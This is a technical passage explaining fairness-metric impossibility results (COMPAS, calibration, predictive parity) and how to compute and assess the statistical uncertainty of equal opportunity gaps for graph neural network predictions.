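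Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the same identity, solved for the false-positive rate, and concludes that groups with equal precision but different base rates can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. The one exception is a model with no false positives, which has a precision of 100% in every group even if it misses many good borrowers. A lender that accepted the 40 and 16 good borrowers above and no defaulters would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, but few real lenders can do this.

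Equal opportunity alone doesn't conflict with predictive parity, because it doesn't constrain false-positive rates. Group 1 has lower base-rate odds, so predictive parity requires its ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate to be four times as high as group 0's. At a true-positive rate of 80%, group 1's false-positive rate must be 2.5%, or 2 out of 80 defaulters.

If the lender's score has the same ROC curve in both groups, a true-positive rate of 80% comes with a false-positive rate of 10% in both. Reducing group 1's false-positive rate to 2.5% at the same true-positive rate would require a more accurate score for that group. The lender could instead satisfy both criteria by accepting 20 defaulters in group 0 rather than 5, which would lower that group's precision to 66.7%. This would benefit only the 15 additional borrowers who will default.

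### The COMPAS dispute

This identity became important because of COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct in both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct.

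In these records, 51% of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. If precision and the true-positive rate were equal across the groups, the identity would imply a false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also rated a larger share of the Black reoffenders as high risk. Some critics said ProPublica's cutoff, a score above 4, was too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences in the error rates at a cutoff of 7.

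COMPAS codes reoffending as 1, so its "positive" outcome is the bad one. Equal opportunity therefore applies to people who would not reoffend, and the favourable prediction is a low-risk rating. The share of these people rated low-risk is 100% minus the false-positive rate in COMPAS's coding. ProPublica therefore found an equal opportunity gap, and Northpointe responded with predictive parity.

### Equal selection rates

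The selection rate also depends on the base rate and the two error rates:

$$\text{selection rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

To match group 0's selection rate of 45% with a true-positive rate of 80%, the lender has to accept 29 defaulters in group 1, a false-positive rate of 36%. Equal opportunity and demographic parity then both hold, but almost two thirds of the loans in group 1 go to people who default. Graph models can also have a small equal opportunity gap and an inflated false-positive rate.

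If the lender insists on equal false-positive rates as well, the model has to be useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this by subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's. With equal error rates and equal selection rates, what remains is

$$(p_0 - p_1)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = 0.$$

So either the base rates are equal, or the model accepts defaulters as often as good borrowers and is no better than random selection at telling them apart.

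In their example, 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers apply for mortgages, and 33% of the experienced group and 10% of the young group repay on time. A classifier that accepts 30% of good borrowers and 30% of defaulters in each group satisfies every criterion they consider. A more useful classifier accepts 70% of good borrowers in each group and 30% of each group overall, but it accepts 10% of experienced defaulters and 25.6% of young defaulters.

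Demographic parity is popular partly because it requires no labels. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks organizations that select people for investigation by profiling to check whether each group's share of those selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues show that this check is equivalent to demographic parity. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on it, because equal selection rates can hide unequal error rates. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for people who use demographic parity because they have no labels, since calculating base rates also requires labels.

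Demographic parity doesn't guarantee equal opportunity either. If the lender accepts all 20 good borrowers and 25 defaulters in group 1, the selection rates are equal, but the true-positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 80% in the other group. If it instead accepts 45 defaulters and no good borrowers in group 1, the selection rates are still equal, but group 1's true-positive rate is zero. In this example, the equal opportunity gap can range from 0 to 80 percentage points even when selection rates are equal.

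If two groups have different base rates, a lender that accepts any good borrowers can satisfy at most two of equal opportunity, demographic parity and predictive parity. The share of a group that consists of accepted good borrowers equals the selection rate times the precision, and also the base rate times the true-positive rate. If the selection rate, precision and true-positive rate were all equal across groups, the base rates would therefore have to be equal too. For example, a lender might accept 20 good borrowers and 5 defaulters from each of two groups of 100 applicants, one with 50 good borrowers and the other with 20. Both groups then have a selection rate of 25% and a precision of 80%, but their true-positive rates are 40% and 100%.

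### How much unfairness is unavoidable?

Exact equality is rare in practice, so it is useful to know how small the gaps can be together. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, split the difference in selection rates into three parts. For a yes-or-no decision,

$$q_0 - q_1 = p_0(\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1) + (1-p_0)(\text{FPR}_0 - \text{FPR}_1) + (p_0 - p_1)(\text{TPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_1),$$

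where $q$ is the selection rate. The last part is the difference in base rates times the model's ability to tell good borrowers from defaulters. Under equalized odds it is the only part left: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the difference between 45% and 24%.

It follows that the selection gap plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps is at least the difference in base rates times either group's TPR − FPR. A lender who keeps TPR − FPR at 70 points in either group must therefore accept a sum of at least 21 points. In the version with equal opportunity and demographic parity, the selection gap is zero, but the false-positive rates differ by 26 points, and TPR − FPR in group 1 falls to 44 points.

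Smola and Smola computed the best achievable trade-off on ten splits of each of three datasets: Adult (income, comparing men and women), COMPAS, and census income data from California. In all 30 cases, exactly equalizing both error rates caused no loss for the group whose outcomes were harder to predict. The entire loss fell on the other group, as in the earlier loan example.

These results also matter for models that first learn a representation of each person, as graph neural networks do. If base rates differ between groups, a representation that has the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each label, carries no information about the label. A method that removes all group information from the representation therefore also makes it useless for predicting the label.

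A limit set in percentage points can understate a difference when errors are rare. If a lender refuses 1% of good borrowers in one group and 3% in another, the gap is only two points, but good borrowers in the second group are three times as likely to be refused. Partly for this reason, *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which proves further impossibility results, measures unfairness as a ratio of the groups' risks.

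### Calibrated scores

So far we have considered only yes-or-no predictions. Many models output a score, which users expect to be able to read as a probability. A score is *calibrated* within groups if 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7 have a positive label, and likewise for every other score. Without this property, a loan officer would have a reason to treat a score of 0.7 differently depending on the applicant's group.

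Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ask when a score can satisfy three conditions:

- It is calibrated within each group.
- People with a positive label have the same average score in both groups (*balance for the positive class*).
- People with a negative label have the same average score in both groups (*balance for the negative class*).

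The two balance conditions extend equal true-positive and false-positive rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these conditions and calibration within groups can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short enough to carry out on the example. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to its number of good borrowers, which is 50 in group 0 and 20 in group 1. Let $y$ be the average score of good borrowers and $x$ that of defaulters. By the balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, so

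$$50x + 50y = 50 \quad \text{and} \quad 80x + 20y = 20.$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Every defaulter gets a score of 0 and every good borrower a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement and rules that use group membership or chance. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, then the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They don't recommend giving up any particular condition.

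For yes-or-no predictions, their calibration condition is stricter than predictive parity because it also requires refused applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups. The lender that accepts no defaulters is an exception to Chouldechova's result but not to this one, because its refused applicants differ between groups. Of the 60 people it refuses in group 0, 10 (17%) would have repaid, compared with 4 of the 84 (5%) it refuses in group 1.

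Giving up one balance condition makes the other two requirements compatible, but has drawbacks. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies calibrated scores that equalize a single *generalized* error rate, which is an average over scores. For instance, the generalized false-negative rate is one minus the average score of people with a positive label.

Suppose good borrowers have an average score of 0.7 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, and the lender can't make either group's scores more accurate. If the scores are calibrated, defaulters must average 0.3 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1. The lender can then equalize the averages for good borrowers only by making group 0's scores less accurate. Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing people at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. Here, replacing half the scores in group 0 with its base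 rate of 0.5 brings good borrowers to an average of 0.6 in both groups. But defaulters now average 0.4 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1, so the gap between the groups' defaulters grows from 0.2 to 0.3.

If good borrowers in group 1 had an average score below 0.5, there would be no solution, because replacing every score in group 0 would lower the average for its good borrowers only to 0.5. When a solution exists, no other calibrated score can do better under the same assumptions. Adding a second error-rate constraint again makes perfect prediction the only solution.

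Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. On Adult, it equalized the generalized false-negative rates of men and women but widened the difference in false-positive rates. On heart-disease data, it needed to change little because a weighted sum of the two error types was already about equal for middle-aged and older adults. On COMPAS, the adjustment was impossible. They suggest collecting more data or better features for the group with the higher error rate, since this can reduce the gap without making anyone's score worse.

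Their result concerns the scores themselves, so it is less damaging to equal opportunity than it may appear. A lender can leave calibrated scores unchanged and satisfy equal opportunity by setting a different decision threshold for each group, although the legal problem with group thresholds remains. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) attributes a general version of this idea to Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who in 2021 worked out when calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates.

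Calibrated scores don't guarantee predictive parity either. Precision can differ between two groups if one has a larger share of very high scores among its members above the threshold. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a selection rule that corrects this. If the scores are off by at most three percentage points, the rule leaves a precision gap of at most six points.

Calibration can also hide discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But if Black applicants mostly live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including many who would repay. Comparing true-positive rates would reveal this,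 so equal opportunity is useful even to someone who cares mainly about calibration.

### Can base rates change?

All these conflicts depend on unequal base rates, which the theorems take as given. Two recent papers relax this assumption.

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, people respond to the decision rule. For example, someone may make more effort to repay if good borrowers reliably get loans. The paper constructs rules that satisfy both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups face different costs and the decision maker sees different signals about them. The precision identity still applies, so such a rule has to equalize the base rates unless it makes no false positives. This might work for a lender that decides about the same population for many years, but it offers little to someone auditing a fixed dataset, where the labels already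 exist.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead transforms the data to represent a world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on features or labels. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are then compatible. This resolves the conflict by assuming that the differences in the real data should not exist, and that assumption needs both a causal model and a moral argument to support it. The transformed labels also no longer record who actually repaid.

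A model that satisfies several fairness criteria may still fail another. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows this for criteria that compare the average of some function of people's features between groups. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as a direction in which to measure it. A finite list of criteria covers only some directions. If the vector isn't zero but every listed criterion holds, the vector lies in a direction the list doesn't cover, and a criterion in that direction fails. The same argument applies to people who share a label, so it also covers error rates.

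This standard is very strict, since any difference between the groups' features violates it, including differences few people would call unfair. A short list of criteria may also capture most of the difference in practice. On COMPAS, the difference remaining after the best two criteria was too small to measure.

### Do unequal error rates show unequal treatment?

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to all criteria based on confusion matrices. They argue that error rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group, and that a decision maker can apply the same standard to everyone and still produce a large gap in error rates between groups.

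To illustrate this with the two groups from the example, suppose the lender's information divides applicants into strong ones, who repay 80% of the time, and weak ones, who repay 5% of the time. These rates are accurate in both groups. Group 0 has 60 strong and 40 weak applicants, and group 1 has 20 strong and 80 weak, so the base rates are still 50% and 20%. The lender accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%.

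| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants, all accepted | 60, of whom 48 repay | 20, of whom 16 repay |
| Weak applicants, all refused | 40, of whom 2 would repay | 80, of whom 4 would repay |
| True-positive rate | 96% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 24% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The equal opportunity gap is 16 points, although people with the same chance of repaying always get the same decision. The lender could close the gap by refusing 10 strong applicants in group 0 while accepting equally strong ones in group 1, or by accepting 64 weak applicants in group 1, of whom about three would repay. Neither change is obviously fairer than the current policy.

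A gap in error rates can mean that the groups face different thresholds, or only that their risks are distributed differently. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a lender discriminates depends on how strong an applicant from each group must be to get a loan, but error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same pattern in Broward County. They estimated each defendant's risk of rearrest for a violent offence; 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for one. They assumed that judges should detain anyone with a risk above 25%. Equalizing the false-positive rates would then require thresholds of 17% and 31%. The paper assigns the lower threshold to Black defendants, but its discussion makes sense only if white defendants face the lower one. Judges would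 then detain some white defendants with a fairly low risk and release some Black defendants with a higher risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, since the victims of violent crime often come from the offender's own community.

Enforcing a group criterion can also increase the errors it targets. On one simulated dataset in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a constraint meant to equalize the share of wrong positive predictions raised that share in both groups.

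One reply is that the risk distribution depends on what the lender knows about applicants. The four good borrowers among the weak applicants in group 1 look like bad risks only because the lender knows too little about them. A feature that identified them would raise the group's true-positive rate to 100%, and by Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument, equal opportunity gives the lender a reason to look for one. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that the shape of the distribution around its mean depends entirely on which features the model uses.

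Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that a gap in error rates indicates poor information. The mean of a group's risk distribution is its base rate, so groups with unequal base rates have different distributions regardless of the features used. In Broward County, the scores ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants (an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.75), yet the false-positive rate for Black defendants was much higher. Worse information can even close the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them all the same average score. With the threshold still at 25%, the false-positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

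This is a problem for anyone who judges a model by its gap alone. It weakens the incentive argument less, because a lender that must satisfy equal opportunity and also cares about its losses would have no reason to discard information.

Chouldechova's analysis supports a different reply, that error rates matter because of their effects on people. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and among people who would not reoffend, the rate of high-risk ratings is 20 percentage points higher in one group. People in that group who would not reoffend then spend an average of 2.4 months longer in prison than their counterparts in the other group, whether the cause is a biased threshold or a difference in risk distributions. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about balance for the negative class, arguing that people in the higher-scoring group who do not reoffend have done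 nothing to deserve their higher scores.

The objection is right that a gap doesn't prove that a lender applied different standards. An auditor who finds one should next check whether the groups faced the same threshold and whether the same score meant the same chance of repaying. If both are true, as in the example, borrowers in group 1 who would repay are still refused more often because the lender can't tell exactly who will repay. Whether the lender should take on more risk to reduce these refusals is a moral question. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that different standards for different groups can be justified, for instance when they improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

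### Individual fairness

The idea that equally risky people should get the same decision is close to *individual fairness*, which *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, defines without reference to groups. It requires a measure $D$ of how different two people are for the task at hand. The model's outputs for them may then differ by at most a constant times that distance:

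$$D'(f(x_i), f(x_j)) \le L \cdot D(x_i, x_j)$$

If the distance between applicants depends only on their chance of repaying, a lender that refuses strong applicants in group 0 and accepts equally strong ones in group 1 violates individual fairness, even if it does so to satisfy equal opportunity. Individual fairness leads to demographic parity only when the two groups are similar enough under the chosen distance. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) points out that whether a model counts as individually fair depends on which distance is chosen. A distance that relies on the sensitive attribute, directly or through proxies, can make a discriminatory model count as fair.

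On graphs, researchers usually start from a matrix $M$ that records how similar each pair of nodes is, and penalize a model for giving similar nodes different representations. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, try to avoid the conflict with equal opportunity by comparing only nodes in the same group. This leaves out comparisons between similar people in different groups, which matter most for discrimination. Of the models compared in their experiments, theirs still had the best individual fairness across the whole population. A full similarity matrix is hard to obtain for a large network, and *FairExpand* (2025) addresses the case where only some similarities are known.

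## Computing the gap from a graph model's predictions

The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true-positive rate between two groups. Its value for the same type of model can vary widely between papers, depending on how each paper splits the graph, counts the groups and averages repeated runs. On a small test set, chance alone can produce a gap of several percentage points.

### From predictions to a gap

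For node classification, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the nodes with known labels into training, validation and test nodes.
2. Train the model on the graph, using only the labels of the training nodes. The validation nodes help to choose settings, such as when to stop training.
3. Predict a label for every test node. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, predict 1 when the model's probability is at least 0.5, which is a common choice.
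4. Keep only the test nodes whose true label is 1.
5. Split these nodes by group, and calculate the share of each group that the model predicted as 1.
6. Subtract one share from the other and drop the sign.

The result is

$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1\right|, \qquad \text{TPR}_s = \frac{\text{TP}_s}{\text{TP}_s + \text{FN}_s},$$

where $\text{TP}_s$ and $\text{FN}_s$ count the true positives and false negatives among the test nodes of group $s$. In pseudocode:

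```
train(model, graph, labels of training nodes)
p = model(graph)                        # one probability per node
for s in {0, 1}:
    positives = test nodes with Y = 1 and S = s
    TPR[s] = share of positives with p >= 0.5
signed_gap = TPR[0] - TPR[1]
delta_EO = |signed_gap|
```

In the loan example, ΔEO is 86% − 72% = 14 percentage points. The 300 applicants who would default do not affect the result, because ΔEO is computed only from positive test nodes. The usable sample is therefore smaller than the full test set, and the gap is undefined if one group has no positive test nodes.

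Some papers write the formula with averages. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) defines ΔEO as the difference between the groups' average ŷ among people with a positive label. In that definition ŷ is the predicted label, so each average is a true-positive rate. But the paper's theoretical analysis of demographic parity uses ŷ for the predicted probability, and averaging probabilities gives a different number. Suppose a model gives every good borrower in one group a probability of 0.9 and every good borrower in the other 0.6. All of them get a loan at a threshold of 0.5, so the gap in true-positive rates is zero, while the gap in average probabilities is 30 points.

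### Are the test nodes visible during training?

In a *transductive* setting, the training graph includes the test nodes, with their features and edges but not their labels. Kipf and Welling trained on Cora this way. In an *inductive* setting, the test nodes and their edges are absent during training. They either join the training graph at prediction time or form a separate graph.

The six steps are the same for transductive and inductive training, but the trained model is different. If Carla is the test node in the first section's example of Anna, Ben and Carla, Ben has three edges during transductive training (counting the one to himself). His own features enter his update with a weight of 0.33, and Carla's features influence his representation. During inductive training, Ben has only two edges, and his own features have a weight of 0.50. When Carla joins the graph at test time, that weight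 drops to 0.33, and the model is applied to a neighbourhood it wasn't trained on.

A transductive gap is measured on people who were already in the network but had no label, such as a bank's existing customers whose loans are still running. An inductive gap is measured on new applicants. If the bank uses the model on new applicants, the inductive gap is the relevant one, and I know of no general reason why the transductive gap should be close to it.

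### Signed gaps, several groups and several classes

The absolute value does not show which group is worse off. ΔEO is the same whether a model favours men or women by five points, so a method that only reverses a disadvantage can appear to have changed nothing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign of the difference and compares each group with everybody outside it.

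With three or more groups, the simplest summary is the largest gap between any two of them. He, Gurukar and Parthasarathy (2022), in *FairMILE*, use the standard deviation of the groups' rates, and also allow for several favourable classes, such as a standard loan and a low-interest loan:

$$\Delta_{EO} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \text{SD}\left(r_{k,1},\, r_{k,2},\, \dots,\, r_{k,G}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of advantaged classes, $G$ is the number of groups, and SD is the standard deviation. $r_{k,g}$ is the share of group $g$'s members belonging in class $k$ that the model assigns to that class. The formula measures how much these shares vary between groups for each class, then averages over the classes.

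With two groups and one advantaged class, this gives half the usual gap, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. The loan example would score 7 instead of 14, so a reader has to double the FairMILE figure before comparing it with the gaps reported in other papers. With many groups, the standard deviation can also make one badly treated group hard to see. If nine groups have a true-positive rate of 80% and a tenth has 50%, the largest gap is 30 points but the standard deviation is only 9. Averaging over classes has a similar effect when only one class has a gap.

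Testing one attribute at a time can also miss gaps between intersecting groups. Suppose a network has the same number of good borrowers in each of four groups, men and women in region A and men and women in region B. Among these good borrowers, the model approves 90% of the men and 70% of the women in region A, and 70% of the men and 90% of the women in region B. The true-positive rate is 80% for men, for women and for each region, so testing either attribute alone shows no gap, although the four groups differ by up to 20 points. Treating every combination as its own group fixes this, but the groups soon become tiny. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found combinations of race and gender with fewer than 50 people in the Adult income data, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band with only one.

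The symbol ΔEO is ambiguous because some papers use it for equalized odds. The loan example has a true-positive gap of 14 points and a false-positive gap of 15, so an equalized-odds summary could be 15 (the larger), 14.5 (the average) or 29 (the sum). The formula shows which metric a paper reports, since equal opportunity uses only cases with Y = 1.

### How much of the gap is chance?

German Credit, one of the most common test datasets in this field, is a graph of 1,000 people, 690 in one group and 310 in the other. About 70% have a positive label. If a quarter of the nodes are held out for testing and both groups have about the same share of positives, the gap is computed from about 174 positives in the test set, roughly 120 from the larger group and 54 from the smaller one.

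A true-positive rate is a proportion, so the standard error of the difference between two groups with true-positive rates $t_0$ and $t_1$ and $n_0$ and $n_1$ positives is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{t_0(1-t_0)}{n_0} + \frac{t_1(1-t_1)}{n_1}}.$$

If both rates are really 80%, this gives

$$\sqrt{0.16 \times \left(\frac{1}{120} + \frac{1}{54}\right)} \approx 0.066,$$

or 6.6 percentage points. The signed gap of a perfectly fair model would therefore vary around zero with a standard deviation of 6.6 points from one test set to the next. Dropping the sign turns every deviation into a positive number, and the average absolute gap is about $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ times the standard error, which is 5.2 points. About one test set in eight would show a gap above 10 points, and about one in eight a gap below 1 point.

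On a test set of this size, the 14-point gap from the loan example would have a 95% interval of about 0 to 27 points, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero. With the 400 and 300 good borrowers in the original example, the interval would be about 8 to 20 points.

Small differences between methods are even harder to interpret. Changing the prediction for one person in the smaller group changes the gap by 1.9 points. Zhu and colleagues report average gaps on German Credit of 0.76 points for their method and 0.99 for a simplified version, a difference of about an eighth of the change from one person's prediction.

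The noise also depends on how many people the model approves. At a true-positive rate of 95%, a fair model would show an average gap of about 2.8 points, compared with 5.2 at 80%. A model that approves more people can therefore get a smaller measured gap without treating the groups more equally. Larger test sets reduce the noise, but slowly. An auditor would need about 10,000 test nodes, in the same proportions as German Credit, to get a 95% interval of plus or minus two points at a true-positive rate of 80%.

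More groups make the problem worse, because the largest pairwise gap is the difference between the highest and lowest measured rates. Suppose 200 positives are divided equally among the groups and the underlying true-positive rate is 80% in every group. The largest measured gap would average about 4.5 percentage points with two groups, 12 with four and 23 with eight. Lum and colleagues found this upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the largest gap and the standard measures of variability.

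They correct it by subtracting the part of the variance that sampling explains. For two groups, their correction amounts to

$$\text{corrected gap}^2 = \text{measured gap}^2 - \text{SE}^2,$$

with negative results set to zero. On German Credit, a measured gap of 8 points would shrink to about 4.6, and anything below 6.6 would become zero. A corrected value of zero means only that the data can't distinguish the gap from noise.

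For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues replace the standard error with a Bayesian calculation. For equal opportunity with their default prior, this means drawing a plausible true-positive rate for each group from a Beta(TP + 1, FN + 1) distribution, taking the difference, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. They use this method when any of the four counts is below 30. On German Credit, the smaller group would have only about 11 false negatives at a true-positive rate of 80%, so their rule would require the Bayesian method.

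They also tested what happens when an auditor ignores uncertainty and flags any gap above 10 points. They trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data and measured demographic parity. For one small intersecting group, the 10-point rule flagged unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while their test gave the same answer in all of them. In the Adult data, the rule made the opposite error by missing a large group whose gap stayed below 10 points but was too consistent to be chance.

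Some groups are too small to test. When a model refuses 30% of the population, Ferrara and colleagues' test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if the model refuses at least six of its members. They calculated this for demographic parity, but the arithmetic is the same for equal opportunity if one counts only people with a positive label. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes smoothing a small group's results with information from a larger reference group. This makes the estimate more stable, but it assumes that the two groups are similar, which is what a fairness test is supposed to check.

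### What the spread over repeated runs measures

Papers usually train each model three or five times and report the average gap with a standard deviation, such as 5.7 ± 5.9. The standard deviation generally measures how much the gap varies between runs, not the uncertainty of the average.

Neural networks start from random weights, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different predictions. If every run uses the same test nodes, the standard deviation across runs reflects only this randomness in training. All five runs use the same 174 positives, so averaging them doesn't remove the sampling error from choosing those nodes. A model could have a gap of 6 points in every run, with a standard deviation close to zero, and still have no gap in the wider population.

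If each run uses a new random split, the spread also includes some of the sampling error. Averaging absolute gaps can also make a model look unfair when it favours neither group on average. For example, signed gaps of +6, −5, +4, −6 and +1 points across five runs average zero, but their absolute values average 4.4 points. With five independent test sets and no true gap, the average signed gap would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, while the average absolute gap would stay near 5.2 points however many runs were added. Reporting the signed gap for each run would solve this without extra computation.

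A fair model tested on many independent samples of German Credit's size would have an absolute gap of about 5.2 ± 4.0. Several published results are similar. In *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (2024), an ordinary GCN has a gap of 5.7 ± 5.9 on German Credit, and GraphSAGE, another standard graph network, has a gap of 4.6 ± 4.6. These figures alone are not evidence that either model treats the groups differently.

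Zhu and colleagues, however, report 25.2 ± 5.9 for a GCN on the same dataset. That is nearly four standard errors from zero, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. The results for FairGNN, a method designed to reduce such gaps, also disagree. Its gap is 3.4 points in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, far below the GCN's, but 10.4 points in the contrastive-regularization experiments, above the GCN's. Differences in data preparation and training could explain these discrepancies. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) warns that disparities affecting minority groups may be sensitive to such choices, and calls for complete access to the datasets.

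The standard error of 6.6 points applies to one model's gap. Two models tested on the same people share much of the same sampling error, so the difference between their gaps can be estimated more precisely than either gap. Estimating that precision requires comparing the models person by person, which can't be done from published averages.

### Why links complicate the intervals

The standard error above assumes that the test nodes are independent draws. But message passing mixes the features of linked nodes, so the model tends to be right or wrong about neighbours together. Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025) even write in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* that transductive graph data contain no individual samples. The edges in German Credit make the dependence between nodes worse. According to *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024), the dataset was originally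 an ordinary table, and its edges link people with similar features.

As an illustration, if the positives fall into clusters of ten and the correlation between the model's successes within a cluster is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error then rises from 6.6 to about 9 points. The actual correlation depends on the graph and the model.

Whether the correction is necessary depends on which people the auditor wants to learn about. The ordinary formula works fairly well for one fixed network if the model is already trained and the test nodes are a random sample of the network's unlabelled people, because the only randomness is in which nodes are chosen. The formula fails when the auditor wants to generalise to next year's applicants or to another city. Links and features will differ there in ways that affect many people at once, so a graph of a thousand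 people is closer to a single observation than to a thousand independent ones.

### Bootstrap intervals

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data. The auditor draws 120 positives from the larger group and 54 from the smaller one, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The auditor recomputes the signed gap on this sample, repeats both steps a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

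*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for a vendor's early-warning system, does this with 5,000 resamples for each group and metric. It keeps the trained model fixed, so the intervals cover uncertainty about the test data but not the effect of retraining. Covering both would require drawing new splits and retraining the model on each.

The bootstrap is simple and works for almost any metric, but it can't add information missing from the sample. If a group has ten positives and the model approves all of them, every resample also has a true-positive rate of 100%, so the interval has zero width. An ordinary bootstrap also treats linked people as independent. Resampling whole communities would preserve many of the links, but the graph must have many separate communities.

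Bootstrapping an absolute gap or a summary of many groups is riskier, because resampling adds more noise to an estimate that noise has already inflated. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance. In 1,000 simulations, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero. Intervals corrected for both sources of noise included it in 99.7% of simulations. On the Adult data, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true-positive rates by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

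### Does conformal prediction solve the problem?

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's output into a set of plausible labels. It uses calibration nodes, which have known labels but take no part in training. Each calibration node gets a score for how badly its true label fits the model's output, for instance one minus the probability the model gave that label. The method picks a cutoff that, say, 90% of these scores fall below. For a new applicant, the set contains every label that scores below the cutoff, which may be "repay", "default" or both. On average over repeated draws of the data, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

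This works on graphs because it requires only *exchangeability*, not independence between nodes. Exchangeability means that swapping calibration and test nodes would not change the joint distribution of their scores. In a transductive setting, this holds for a graph neural network that never used the calibration or test labels.

*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several fairness criteria, including equal opportunity, and tests it on three graphs. For each candidate cutoff, the algorithm estimates how often the prediction sets of people with a given advantaged label contain that label, separately for each group. It then picks the smallest cutoff that keeps the largest difference between any two groups within a chosen limit. The same cutoff can apply to everyone, so the method needs group membership for calibration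 but not for new applicants.

The framework therefore covers equal opportunity on graphs, but it limits a gap in what the sets contain rather than the gap in the classifier's own true-positive rates. If every applicant's set is {repay, default}, every good borrower's set contains "repay" and the gap is zero, but the bank can't tell from the sets whom to approve. Vadlamani and colleagues observed such full sets, with zero disparity, in some experiments on census data. The limit would apply to actual loans only if the bank lent to everyone whose set contained "repay", instead of using a threshold of 0.5.

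Small groups are also a problem. Vadlamani and colleagues bound each group's coverage to within 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration nodes in the group with the relevant label. This bound holds on average over many calibration sets, and coverage from a single set can vary by more. With 140 nodes and 90% coverage, 1/(n + 1) is 0.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 2.5 percentage points.

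Their experiment on Pokec-n, a sample from a Slovak social network, illustrates the difficulty. They crossed region with gender to get four groups and used four classes, which split about 2,200 calibration nodes into sets of at most a few hundred, fewer than the roughly 1,000 recommended in the literature they cite. The measured disparity was slightly above their limit of 10 points.

### Missing or inferred groups

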